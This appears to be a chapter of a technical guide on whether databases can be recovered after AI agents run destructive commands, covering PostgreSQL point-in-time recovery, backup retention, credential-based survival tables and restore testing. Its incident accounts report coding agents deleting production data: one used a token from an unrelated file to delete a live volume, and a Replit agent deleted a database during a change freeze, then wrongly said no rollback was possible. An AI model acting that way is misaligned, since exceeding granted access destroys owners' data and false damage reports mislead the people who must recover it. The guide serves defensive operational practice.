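Database textbooks use "recoverable" in an older sense. They call a schedule (the order in which transactions read, write and commit) recoverable if no transaction commits before the ones whose changes it has read. Suppose one transaction changes a price to $5, and another reads that price, records an invoice and commits. If the first transaction then rolls back, the invoice uses a price that never took effect, and the database can no longer roll the invoice back. PostgreSQL prevents this by never letting a transaction read another's uncommitted changes. Every schedule it runs is therefore recoverable in the textbook sense, including the one in which the agent deletes 9,000 orders and commits, even though the deletion can no longer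 be rolled back.

### A full copy and a log

PostgreSQL records every change to its data files in a write-ahead log (WAL), mainly so that the server can recover after a crash. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* describes how an administrator who saves the log can also use it to undo mistakes. This requires a full copy of the data files and an unbroken sequence of log files from the time the copy began. The server starts with the copy, repeats the logged changes in order, and stops at the moment the administrator chooses.

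The copy doesn't have to be consistent. If a program copies the files while customers are placing orders, some files will be newer than others, but the replay corrects the differences. The target has to be later than the end of the copy because the files don't agree with each other until the replay reaches that point.

The server splits the log into segments, normally of 16 MB, and eventually reuses the old files. Before it reuses a segment, a command supplied by the administrator has to copy that segment to an archive. The server keeps the segment and retries until the command reports success, after which it may recycle the original. A script that reports success when the archive disk is full will therefore leave a permanent gap in the archive, and nobody will notice it until a restore fails.

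The server archives a segment only once it is full, which can take hours on a quiet database. Until then, the latest changes exist only on the server. The `archive_timeout` setting makes the server start a new segment after a fixed time. According to PostgreSQL's manual, a minute or so is reasonable.

This method rebuilds every database on the server and can't restore just one table. It leaves out the configuration files, which people edit by hand.

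### Returning to 10:14:04

Suppose the full copy started on Sunday at 00:00 and took 40 minutes, and the agent's `DELETE` ran and committed on Wednesday at 10:14:05. The administrator wants the database as it stood one second earlier. On a spare server she puts Sunday's files in place, creates an empty file called `recovery.signal`, and adds two settings:

```
restore_command = 'cp /mnt/archive/%f %p'
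recovery_target_time = '2026-09-30 10:14:04+00'
```

The first setting specifies how the server fetches archived segments. When she starts the server, it replays about three days and ten hours of changes and stops at the first transaction that committed after 10:14:04. The spare server now holds all 40,000 orders and everything else committed by 10:14:04.

If the last segment isn't in the archive yet, she can run `pg_switch_wal()` on the live server to close it early. Managed services handle this automatically but have a similar lag. On Amazon's managed database service, RDS, the latest restorable time is typically within the last five minutes.

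The replay goes by the time of the commit rather than the time the agent ran the command. If the `DELETE` ran at 10:14:05 in a transaction that the agent committed at 10:20, a target of 10:19 would leave out the deletion and keep five more minutes of other work than a target of 10:14. By default, the replay includes a transaction that committed exactly at the target time, as Crunchy Data's *Recovery Target Settings* explains, so a target equal to the commit time would repeat the deletion.

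PostgreSQL also lets administrators stop recovery at a transaction number but, according to its manual, no tool identifies the right number with any accuracy. That seems too pessimistic. PGSessions' *PostgreSQL Recovery Targets* (2023) gives a worked example that uses `pg_waldump`, which prints log entries, to trace a wrong `DELETE` to transaction 176701, which committed at 14:29:05.708534. On a busy table, though, somebody would still have to tell the harmful deletion from the legitimate ones.

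A harness can run `SELECT pg_create_restore_point('before_agent')` at the start of each session. The administrator can then give that name as the recovery target instead of searching for the right time.

If she chooses the wrong moment, she can return to Sunday's copy and pick another target. Each completed recovery starts a new timeline, and the server puts that timeline's number in the names of the log segments it writes from then on, so the new log doesn't overwrite the old one.

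### When one segment is missing

If the archive is missing the segment that the server began on Tuesday at 09:00, a replay from Sunday's copy stops at that point. The later segments are intact but can't be used with this copy, because each logged change applies to the files as the changes before it left them.

| What the archive holds | Latest usable state before the error | Good work lost |
|---|---|---|
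| Sunday's copy and every segment | Wednesday 10:14:04 | About a second |
| The same, without the segment from Tuesday 09:00 | Tuesday 09:00 | 25 hours 14 minutes |
| The same gap, but with another full copy made on Tuesday at noon | Wednesday 10:14:04 | About a second |

An owner who accepts losing up to 24 hours of data would have to call this database unrecoverable because of one 16 MB file. More frequent full copies shorten the replay and reduce the damage from a gap, which affects only restores that have to pass through it.

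Before version 13 came out in 2020, a server that couldn't reach the recovery target recovered as much as it could and then opened for normal use without warning. On version 12, the administrator might have reopened the shop without noticing that more than a day of orders was missing. Eisentraut called this behavior "pretty wrong" in *Fail if recovery target is not reached* and turned it into a fatal error. Newer servers shut down with the message "recovery ended before configured recovery target was reached", and she has to set an earlier target, such as Tuesday at 08:59, to recover the remaining data.

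The same message can appear even when the log is complete. Kishan (2022), in *BUG #17375*, posted the output of a version 13.5 server that replayed 13 segments, found no next one, and shut down. He worked out that nobody had changed the database between his backups, so the log had no transaction after his target where the replay could stop. Setting the target to the exact time of the last transaction also failed. Tom Lane, a PostgreSQL developer, defended the error, arguing that there is no good way to be sure no log is missing. Kishan also found that a restore works if some transaction follows the target, so a scheduled job that commits a trivial change before each log backup would remove the doubt about whether the log is complete.

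### Dumps, snapshots, replicas and history queries

A logical dump is an export of table definitions and rows, which PostgreSQL users make with `pg_dump`. The administrator can restore a single table from it, on another server or with another provider. She can't replay the log on top of it, because the log records changes to data files, which the dump doesn't contain. A shop with Sunday's dump and every log segment since then can restore its database only to Sunday's state.

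A volume snapshot preserves the whole disk under the database as it was at one moment. The hosting company Railway recommends, in *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, using snapshots, log-based recovery and dumps together for any live service. Its customers can schedule daily snapshots, which it keeps for 6 days, as well as weekly and monthly ones. The guide warns that restoring a snapshot removes any newer ones, but Railway's *Backups* page says they stay on the old volume, which remains in the project. Because the two pages conflict, a customer should assume that newer snapshots will be lost until somebody has tested a restore.

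| Way back | What it restores | To which moments |
|---|---|---|
| Logical dump | Chosen tables or a whole database | The time of each dump |
| Volume snapshot | The whole disk | The time of each snapshot |
| Full copy and log | Every database on the server | Any moment in the window |
| Ordinary replica | The current data | None in the past |
| Soft-deleted rows | Rows that the application has hidden | Any time until someone purges them |
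| History query | One table, sometimes a whole database | Any moment in the window |

A replica is a second server that continuously applies the changes made on the main one, so it can take over if the main server breaks down. It also copies mistakes, as a synced folder does, so it soon lacks the same 9,000 orders and doesn't replace a backup. The documentation for Pigsty, a packaged version of PostgreSQL, makes this point and lists one exception, a replica set to apply changes after a delay. With a delay of one hour, someone has to notice the error by 11:14 on Wednesday and stop the replica before it applies the deletion.

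Applications often soft-delete rows by filling in a column such as `deleted_at` and hiding every row where it has a value. Clearing the column restores the row. Only the application follows this convention, so an agent with direct access to the database can still issue a real `DELETE`. The column also doesn't help after an `UPDATE` that overwrites every price in a table.

Data warehouses, which are databases for large-scale analysis, often let users query past versions of their data directly. In Snowflake, a user can add `BEFORE(STATEMENT => ...)` to a query, with the identifier of the agent's command, to see the table as it was just before that command. The user doesn't have to guess a time or build a second server. Snowflake's *Understanding & using Time Travel* also covers `UNDROP TABLE`, which restores a dropped table but fails if another table has the same name. If an agent drops a table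 and creates an empty replacement with the same name, the owner has to rename the replacement before restoring the original.

### How long the history lasts

The limits in the next table come from AWS's *Backup retention period*, Google Cloud's *Configure point-in-time recovery (PITR)* and *Data retention with time travel and fail-safe*, and Snowflake's documentation.

| Product | Window the owner can set | Point to watch |
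|---|---|---|
| Amazon RDS | 0 to 35 days | 0 switches automated backups off |
| Google Cloud SQL for MySQL | 1 to 7 days, or 1 to 35 on Enterprise Plus | Needs scheduled backups as well as the log |
| Snowflake | 0 or 1 day, or up to 90 for permanent tables on Enterprise | The default is 1 day, and 0 switches history off |
| Google BigQuery | 2 to 7 days | The default is 7 days |

The default backup retention period on Amazon RDS is seven days for a database created in the web console, but one day for a database created through the command line or the API. An agent would normally use the command line or the API, so a database it sets up may have only a one-day window. If an error made on Friday evening isn't noticed until Monday morning, it is then too late for automatic recovery. Such a window breaks the retention rule, which requires it to cover the whole detection delay.

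Shortening the window can remove history that already exists. If the owner of a Snowflake table cuts it from ten days to one, users can no longer reach the older nine days. An agent told to lower the storage bill could do this without changing any current row. In BigQuery, a deleted table keeps the window that applied when it was deleted, so shortening the window later doesn't affect it.

Both warehouses keep old data for seven more days after the window ends, but customers can't query it and have to ask the provider's support staff to recover it. Snowflake's *Understanding and viewing Fail-safe* describes this recovery as best effort only and gives an expected time of several hours to several days. An owner with a deadline of tomorrow evening shouldn't count data as recoverable during those seven days.

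Someone who deletes an entire RDS database server can choose to retain its automated backups. These still expire on the old schedule until none are left, according to AWS's *Retaining automated backups*, but a final snapshot doesn't expire.

### What UPDATE, TRUNCATE and DROP leave behind

Like a `DELETE`, an `UPDATE` leaves the old version of each changed row on the disk until the next clean-up. There may be no command that reverses the update. Subtracting 2 reverses `SET price = price + 2` if nobody has changed the prices since, but after `SET price = 0` the old prices can't be calculated from the table's current values.

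`TRUNCATE` empties a table and leaves no dead rows to find. The table's definition survives, so an application may keep using the empty table without showing an error. `DROP TABLE` also removes the definition, indexes and permissions, and with the `CASCADE` option it removes views that depend on the table. Someone who restores the rows from a dump may have to recreate those views separately. Log-based recovery handles these commands the same way, because recovering to a point just before the commit leaves out everything the command did.

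PostgreSQL can roll back `TRUNCATE` and `DROP TABLE` while the transaction is open. MySQL commits automatically when it runs either command, so neither can be rolled back. An agent that learned on PostgreSQL to type `BEGIN` before anything dangerous will not be protected from these commands in MySQL.

### Reversing a schema migration

A schema migration is a script that changes the structure of a database, for instance by adding a column. Many programming frameworks pair each migration with a reverse script, and the pair can look like a guarantee that the change is reversible. Suppose an agent decides that nobody uses the customers' phone numbers:

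| Script | Command | Column `phone` afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | `ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone` | Absent |
| Reverse | `ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN phone text` | Present, and empty in every row |

The reverse script recreates the dropped column's name and type but none of its values. If the test of recovery compares only table definitions, this counts as a full restoration. PostgreSQL keeps the old values in its data files for a time, but the new column isn't linked to them, and no SQL command can bring them back.

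Other migrations lose information less visibly. A script that joins first and last names into one column can't be reliably reversed, because "Anna Maria Lopez" could split in two places. Reversing a harmless migration can also destroy data. If a team adds a `notes` column in June and the agent reverses that migration in September, the agent deletes three months of notes.

History queries are less useful after a schema change than after a `DELETE`. Snowflake applies the table's current structure when it shows old rows, so a query for Tuesday's customers won't show a column that someone dropped on Wednesday. BigQuery's time travel doesn't restore a table's metadata. On PostgreSQL, some forms of `ALTER TABLE` write a new copy of the whole table, and that copy leaves out the dead rows left by any earlier mistake.

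A safer migration renames the `phone` column to `phone_old` and drops it only after the detection delay has passed. Until then, the reverse script can restore the phone numbers by renaming the column back.

### Checks before a destructive command

The easiest check before a `DELETE` is to run its condition as a query. If `SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE customer_id < 1000` returns 9,000, a user who expected about 50 test orders will call off the deletion. If the count is as expected, the agent should open a transaction, run the `DELETE`, compare the number of deleted rows with the earlier count, and commit only if they match. It shouldn't leave the transaction open while it waits hours for an answer, because other people can't change those rows until the transaction ends.

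For a small deletion, the agent can first copy the rows with `CREATE TABLE orders_saved AS SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id < 1000`. The copy has to cover every table the deletion will affect. Many databases automatically delete an order's items along with the order, and `orders_saved` doesn't contain those items. The copy is also in the same database, so it won't help if the agent later drops that database.

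For a larger change, the administrator can create a named restore point, call `pg_switch_wal()`, and wait until the segment arrives in the archive. PostgreSQL's `pg_stat_archiver` view shows the last segment archived and when. Its failure count is less reliable because it omits some failures, such as a missing archive program.

| Way back | Signs that it is missing |
|---|---|
| `ROLLBACK` | The client commits each command automatically, or the command is `DROP TABLE` or `TRUNCATE` on MySQL |
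| Dead rows | The command is `TRUNCATE` or `DROP TABLE`, or a clean-up has run since the change |
| Full copy and log | `archive_mode` is off, `wal_level` is `minimal`, segment numbers skip, or no full copy has finished since someone switched archiving on |
| Managed recovery | The retention period is 0, or the latest restorable time has stopped advancing |
| Logical dump | The file is empty, or `pg_restore --list` doesn't show the table |
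| Volume snapshot | No snapshot predates the change, or the last one that does will expire before anyone checks the data |
| Delayed replica | The delay is zero, or shorter than the detection delay |
| Soft-deleted rows | The agent's command is a real `DELETE`, or the table has no column for marking deletions |
| History query | `SHOW TABLES` in Snowflake lists a `retention_time` of 0, or a BigQuery table is external or temporary |

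The `wal_level` setting is worth checking even where a backup program reports success every night. At `minimal`, according to PostgreSQL's *Write Ahead Log*, the log keeps little more than the server needs to recover from a crash, so it can't bring a full copy forward to Wednesday morning. A change to the setting takes effect only when the server restarts, and the administrator then needs a new full copy before the recovery window begins. Railway similarly warns its customers that turning on point-in-time recovery doesn't let them restore a database to a time before they turned it on.

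## Checking that copies survive the action that destroys the data

Some commands delete the live data and its backups together, and some credentials give access to both. Before relying on a backup, an administrator has to work out whether it would survive each destructive action the agent could take, and who could restore from it afterwards.

### The table to fill in

Each row of the table lists a destructive action and the credential (a password, key or token) that permits it. Each column is a copy from the inventory, and each cell records whether that copy survives the action and who can restore from it. Suppose the shop from the last section has daily snapshots of its server's disk, a full copy and log in a storage bucket in the same cloud account, and a weekly dump stored with another company.

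| Action and credential | Disk snapshots | Full copy and log | Weekly dump |
|---|---|---|---|
| `DROP TABLE orders`, with the database password | Survive; administrator | Survive; administrator | Survives; owner |
| Delete the server and its disk, with the cloud key | Unknown | Survive; administrator | Survives; owner |
| Empty the bucket, with the cloud key | Survive; administrator | Destroyed | Survives; owner |
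| Close the cloud account, with the owner's login | Destroyed | Destroyed | Survives; owner |

The cloud key appears in two rows, and an agent that holds it can take both actions. A copy protects against that key only if it survives both, so here the shop can count only on the weekly dump.

If nobody knows whether a copy would survive the deletion, it should count as destroyed until somebody finds out. The administrator may find the answer in the provider's documentation. If not, the administrator can create a small scratch database, make the same kinds of copies, delete the database with the same kind of credential, and check which copies remain.

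Building the rows from credentials is safer than building them from commands, because some commands destroy data without looking destructive. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes one in Prisma, a database toolkit whose engineering team Madden leads. To plan a change to the tables, older versions of Prisma wipe a disposable "shadow database" without asking, then replay all past changes in it. If someone has entered the live database's address as the shadow database's address, planning a change erases the live data. The administrator should therefore list every credential the agent can read, including those in files unrelated to its task, and write down the worst thing each one permits.

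### PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms and kept its database with Railway. On Friday 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), PocketOS's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test version of the system. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the disk on which a Railway service stores its data. It found a token in an unrelated file and used Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands, to make a single request to delete the volume, which held the live database.

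Crane had made the token to add and remove web domains, and he didn't know it could delete anything else. He blames Railway for offering no narrower kind. Abdelwahab disagrees in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident. He lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the steps for creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that Crane's had the widest access of all. Either way, a row headed "domain token" would have had to include deleting the production volume.

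In Railway's dashboard, the website its customers use, the same deletion would have waited 48 hours. The API ran it at once.

The two sides then described different losses. Crane wrote in his 25 April post that the volume's backups were lost with it and that his newest usable backup was three months old. He quoted Railway's warning in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, including those who have not set up backups. The API request had set off a cascading delete, which removes a record and those attached to it, and this made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

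Railway had an interest in giving a reassuring account, but Crane confirmed the most important part, that the data was recovered. He had been wrong about what Railway still held, though he correctly described what he could see and use himself. The Daily WTF had already doubted that the backups were stored on the deleted volume. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway restored from, how often it makes disaster backups or how long it keeps them.

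With hindsight, the table for that Friday looks like this:

| Action and credential | Volume backups | Railway's offsite copies | Three-month-old backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the volume in the dashboard, with Crane's login | Probably survive for 48 hours; Crane | Survive; Railway only | Survives; Crane |
| Delete the volume through the API, with the domain token | Unavailable to Crane | Survive; Railway only | Survives; Crane |
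| Drop the tables, with the database password | Survive; Crane | No promise of a restore | Survives; Crane |

### Recoverable for whom, and who knew?

Crane could not recover the data on his own without losing three months of bookings, but Railway could recover much more. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying the restore took 30 minutes once the two were in touch, and reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday.

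The rental firms needed the data by Saturday morning, but it wasn't restored in time, and staff had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. The restore took half an hour, but it came after roughly two days in which Crane hadn't reached anyone who could tell him it was possible. He had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether the data could be recovered. Crane said afterwards that Cooper stepped in "the moment he found out", which is hard to reconcile with the first post because it already quotes a reply from Cooper, although Crane doesn't say when that reply arrived. An entry such as "survives; Railway only" therefore needs a contact who will answer, and the time taken to get an answer counts towards the deadline, as the reading time does.

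Railway's engineers presumably knew that disaster backups existed. But by definition, a state is recoverable only if the named party can carry out a recovery procedure with the knowledge it has, and on Saturday neither Crane nor the people he had reached could name one. Anyone at PocketOS who called the database recoverable on Friday morning would have had only the documentation to rely on, and it indicated that the database wasn't. The later recovery was good luck for the customer and doesn't make Friday's setup safe.

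The first version of the story is also still in circulation despite the correction. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in a public incident database with text written by AI, still reports that the agent deleted "all backups". Anyone who estimates recovery rates from such entries will count this case as a total loss.

Railway has since made deletions through the API wait 48 hours too, and it also delays deleting the backups. A reply on Railway's behalf in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, explains that dashboard deletions already had this grace period, but the API call took a separate path without it. The table needs a row for each way of deleting the volume because a delay on one may not apply to another.

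In its documentation, Railway still warns that wiping a volume deletes all backups. According to its guide to PostgreSQL backups, only dumps kept offsite survive if someone deletes the volume or the project. A customer should fill in the table from these narrower promises, because the blog post about disaster backups commits Railway to very little. The guide mentions storage outside Railway as an option, but in its worked example the customer creates the bucket for the dumps inside the same project. An account-wide token gives access to everything in the account, presumably including that bucket.

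### The same provider and a different command

A few weeks after the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer asked for help in docrocket-mad's thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A PostgreSQL schema is a named group of tables, and `DROP SCHEMA ... CASCADE` deletes the group and everything in it. The customer, a children's science education business, had lost its bookings, customer records and financial records 20 minutes before posting. The thread doesn't mention an agent, and a person may well have typed the command.

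The dashboard showed no backups. The customer had read Abdelwahab's post and asked Railway to check its disaster backups, as it had for PocketOS. The answer pinned as the solution on the forum was that the two cases were "very different scenarios". Railway has safeguards against the deletion of a volume, which is an event in its infrastructure. Here the volume was intact and working, but the database had carried out a valid command, and Railway couldn't roll back individual queries for a customer who had made no backups.

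It is unclear from the reply whether Railway had an offsite copy of this volume from before 8:45 that morning, which would have contained the schema. Perhaps no such copy existed, or the safeguard for deleted volumes is a snapshot taken at deletion, which would be useless here. Or Railway may have had a copy but no procedure for using it in such a case. The result for the customer was the same, so the cell should read "no".

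This customer had one remaining way to recover the data. Before restarting anything, they had saved the database's data files, and they were trying to extract the lost rows from the write-ahead log. They closed the thread without reporting whether it worked. They also asked Railway to supply its PostgreSQL template with a trigger that stops destructive commands, or with a service that automatically sends dumps to outside storage, or at least to document more clearly that its backup feature does not protect against a `DROP` inside the database. The last request was partly unfair. There was no volume backup from the previous night, but one would have survived the command.

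### Asking the agent

An agent can be wrong about which copies of the data survive, so its word is not enough for filling in the table or for finding out what is left after an accident. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was trying out Replit, a service in which an agent builds and runs applications. During a declared freeze on changes, the agent deleted his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune reported. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work and, in his words as quoted by LatestLY, that "it had destroyed all database versions". Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got the data back.

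Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by The Stack that the company had backups and a one-click restore for a project's entire state. According to Replit's current documentation, each checkpoint includes the database's contents. So the correct entry was "survives; Lemkin", but the agent had reported "destroyed". If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding months of work by hand instead of restoring it.

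In the PocketOS case, the agent made the more dangerous error. According to its later explanation, it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but the volume was certainly not confined to staging.

Some agents report better. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes how Claude, asked to update page numbers, deleted a professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Claude left a message saying that the files were gone and "not restored", and asked whether he could get them back from Dropbox, which he did. The message was useful because it separated the damage from the possible remedy and left the remedy to someone who could check it. In all three cases, a person determined whether copies had survived by looking in the storage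 system, and the entries in the table should come from there too.

### Copies that went with the server

One command deleted the course platform DataTalks.Club's database and its snapshots. Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, described the loss first-hand in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and Fortune (2026) also reported the main facts. Grigorev managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and records the ones it manages in a state file. In February 2026 he began adding a second website to the same setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although his agent, Claude Code, had advised him to keep the two sites separate.

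He had a new computer, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing infrastructure and began creating duplicates. He stopped it, asked the agent to delete the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old Terraform folder across. The agent unpacked the folder, replacing the new state file with the old one. It then ran `terraform destroy`, reasoning that Terraform should remove whatever it had created. But the state file now listed the production system, so the command removed the live database, the network and the servers.

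Amazon's database service had made a snapshot at 2 a.m. every night, but when Grigorev looked at about 11 p.m., he found none. The event log still recorded that night's backup, but clicking on the entry opened nothing. AWS later confirmed that the request to delete the database had included deleting its snapshots. An accurate backup log is therefore not evidence that a copy still exists.

AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his account, and it became available about 24 hours after the deletion. He had upgraded his support plan at midnight, adding about 10 percent to his bill, to get a faster answer. The restored database had 1,943,200 rows in its table of course answers alone.

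In both this case and PocketOS, the provider had a copy the customer couldn't see. These two rescues are well known, but they don't establish a general policy, and the customer with the dropped schema got no such help. An owner shouldn't include a hidden copy in δ unless the provider has promised in writing to keep it and restore from it.

Sometimes no copy of the lost work survives. In October 2026 the Swedish edition of the television contest *The Challenge* lost its finished season weeks before broadcast. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server was to blame, but the channel, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The channel's programme director said that the backup system had failed. The raw footage survived,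 but it isn't a copy of the edit. Editors can use it to make the season again, which Aftonbladet estimated would take several hundred days of work, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*.

### Why a second copy may add little

Suppose that each of two copies has a 5 percent chance of being useless when someone needs it, because of faults such as a backup job that stopped running. If the faults are independent, the chance that both copies fail together is

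0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25 percent. Now suppose that one credential can delete both copies, and that on 2 percent of the occasions when someone needs them, this has just happened. On the other 98 percent the ordinary faults apply as before:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.02245

That is about 2.2 percent, nine times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the credential. If the original 5 percent already included the credential, the result is still about 2.1 percent.

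| Arrangement | Chance of losing every copy |
|---|---|
| Two copies, nothing in common | 0.25% |
| Two copies, both within reach of the credential | 2.2% |
| Three copies, all within reach | 2.0% |
| Two copies, one of them out of reach | 0.35% |

A third copy under the same credential hardly helps, because the probability of recovery can't rise above 0.98 however many such copies the firm adds. An owner who requires δ = 0.99 can't reach it by buying more storage. Moving one of the two existing copies out of that credential's reach helps far more and may cost nothing extra.

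These percentages are averages over every occasion when the shop might need a restore, many of which are disk failures or bad updates. When the agent uses the credential to delete everything, the chance of losing both copies is 100 percent. At DataTalks.Club, the command that destroyed the data also removed the backups. The check therefore has a row for each action. Someone judging whether an agent can be trusted with a database needs the rows for the agent's actions, because an average that includes disk failures overstates the chance that a copy survives them.

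Copies can also share dependencies besides credentials. Grigorev's snapshots depended on the database server existing. Two encrypted copies may need the same key, and two backup jobs may run the same faulty script. Once the table is filled in, it helps to check each pair of copies for a single event that would remove both.

### Separate accounts, write-once storage and delayed deletion

The simplest change is to take the credential away from the agent, which removes its rows from the table. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recommends this for production credentials. The paper's pipeline of agents rebuilt 96 reported incidents in a test setting. Of the 72 incidents with real harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent was doing what its task required and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a database shared between development and the live site. The paper gives that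 same cause for the Replit deletion. But people hold dangerous credentials too, so the copies still need their own protection.

The owner keeps one copy in a separate account that the production credentials can't open. Ideally, the backup account fetches the data using a password that only allows reading the database. If the production server sends the data instead, it needs permission to write to the backup account but must not be able to delete or overwrite earlier copies. The separation is lost if the same laptop holds the logins for both accounts, since an agent searching for a token can find either. Grigorev was also considering separate accounts for development and production. That keeps an agent's experiments away from the live data, but it doesn't protect the backups from someone working in production.

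**Write-once storage** refuses to delete or change a copy before a set date, whichever credential makes the request. On Amazon's S3, the strict form of this lock applies even to the account's main user, although closing the account still removes the data. Two weaker settings are easy to confuse with it, and Grigorev switched on both after his accident. Versioning keeps the earlier versions of a deleted file, but a credential with permission to delete versions can remove those too. Deletion protection makes a service refuse to delete a database until somebody turns the protection off, which Grigorev notes a command can do. Such obstacles slow people down more than they slow agents. Madden points out that tools often name the overriding option in the error message, so an agent trying to finish its task can see what to do next.

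A strict lock also prevents the owner from deleting the copy, so if a locked copy contains a customer's records and the firm has promised to erase them within 30 days, the lock must end by then.

Railway chose delayed deletion as its remedy. A volume recovered this way is complete, whereas a nightly dump may lack a day's work. But the delay has to satisfy the retention rule. If an agent deletes a volume at 17:00 on Friday and the staff notice at 09:00 on Monday, 64 hours have passed and a 48-hour delay will have run out on Sunday. The owner also has to check which credentials can cut the delay short.

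| Does a usable copy survive? | Volume deleted, noticed within an hour | Volume deleted, noticed after 64 hours | `DROP SCHEMA` | Agent holds the administrator's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly dump in a separate account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the key doesn't open that account |
| Nightly dump in write-once storage | Yes | Yes, until the lock ends | Yes | Yes, unless the key can close the account |
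| 48-hour delay on deleting the volume | Yes, with no work lost | No | No | Only if the key can't end the delay |

A small firm can sensibly combine a delay on every deletion with a nightly dump stored in a separate account. The delay covers mistakes that people notice at once, and the dump covers most of the rest. The firm can also lock the dump's storage if its promises about erasing data allow it. Someone other than the agent should hold the login to the backup account, and a second person should know where to find that login. Otherwise, a copy of the table will again survive with nobody able to restore it in time.

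## Testing the restore and protecting later work

A backup can survive the agent's command and still be useless. It might be empty, or take three days to read when the owner has only one day. Nobody can be sure a backup works until somebody has restored the data from it.

### GitLab's empty bucket

On the evening of 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, was trying to repair the standby copy of its main PostgreSQL database. The repair required an empty data directory on the standby server, but the engineer ran the delete command on the live server by mistake. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the command removed about 300 GB in the second or two before the engineer stopped it.

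The company appeared to have several ways back:

| Way back | Condition that night |
|---|---|
| Daily dump in a storage bucket | The bucket was empty |
| Daily disk snapshots | Nobody had switched them on for the database servers |
| Standby server | Engineers had already wiped it for the repair |
| Daily snapshot for the test environment | Usable, but almost 24 hours old |

The dumps had failed because the job used version 9.2 of `pg_dump` on a version 9.6 database. The software chose the version by looking at the data directory, and the job ran on a server that didn't have one, so it used the older version by default. Each failure triggered an email, but the mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication, so the staff couldn't tell that the backups were failing. They had left the disk snapshots off because they assumed the other backups were enough.

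GitLab recovered most of the data only because an engineer had taken an extra snapshot about six hours earlier, for an unrelated test. Copying the data back from slow disks took around 18 hours. The copy also lacked webhooks, the settings that make GitLab notify other programs of events, because the company strips them from test copies to prevent accidental notifications. The engineers had to extract the webhooks separately. They couldn't recover the work done after the snapshot, which they estimated at no fewer than 5,000 projects, a similar number of comments and about 700 user accounts.

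One attempt to restore from the bucket would have exposed the fault. Nobody had made one because nobody was responsible for testing the backups.

### Running a restore test

Some tools check a backup without restoring it. PostgreSQL's `pg_verifybackup` compares a full backup with a list of files that the server made when it took the backup, and finds many common problems. But its manual page advises users to also perform test restores and check that the data looks correct. Google is stricter and trusts only a test of the whole restore process.

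For the shop's `orders` table, a test could go as follows:

1. Choose a moment within the retention window and note some facts about the data at that time, such as the number of orders. These facts should come from a source other than the backup, such as the payment company's records.
2. Give the written instructions to someone who didn't write them, along with only the credentials that the named party would have in an emergency.
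3. Start the clock and restore the database to an empty server that can't email customers or charge their cards.
4. Compare the result with the facts from step 1, then open the shop's application and look up some orders.
5. Record the measurements and delete the restored copy, which contains customers' details.

Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* recommends judging a recovery test by data integrity, recovery time and recovery point. For agents, checking permissions is also worthwhile, because the owner may have to revoke the credentials of an agent that has just caused damage.

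| Measure | What to record | A problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing or altered rows, files and settings | The missing webhooks at GitLab |
| Age of the data | Time between the newest restored change and the target | A best copy that is six hours old |
| Time taken | From the alarm until people can work again | 18 hours of copying |
| Permissions | Every login, key and person the restore needed | An offsite store that closes at night |

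The owner can check whether the restored copy's age is within λ, the most good work they will give up, and whether the restore finished within the deadline T. If the tester has to phone a colleague for a password, the restore depends on that colleague, and P is missing a permission.

Google recommends automating these tests and running them continuously, with an alarm that goes off when reports of success stop arriving. Such an alarm would have worked at GitLab, where the reports of failure got lost. But a scheduled script uses its own credentials, so people still need to run the restore by hand from time to time to check that the administrator's login works.

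### How many successes support a probability

The definition of a recoverable state includes δ, the lowest acceptable probability of success. If each restore succeeds independently with probability R, then n restores in a row all succeed with probability Rⁿ. For R = 0.95 and n = 59, that is about 0.048. A procedure with a reliability below 95 percent would therefore succeed 59 times in a row less than 5 percent of the time, so 59 straight successes support a claim of 95 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence.

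Quality Digest gives the general formula, where C is the confidence and the result is rounded up:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

| Reliability, at 95% confidence | Successes needed, with no failures | Duration at one test a week |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | Almost 7 months |
| 95% | 59 | Over a year |
| 99% | 299 | Almost 6 years |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 57 years |

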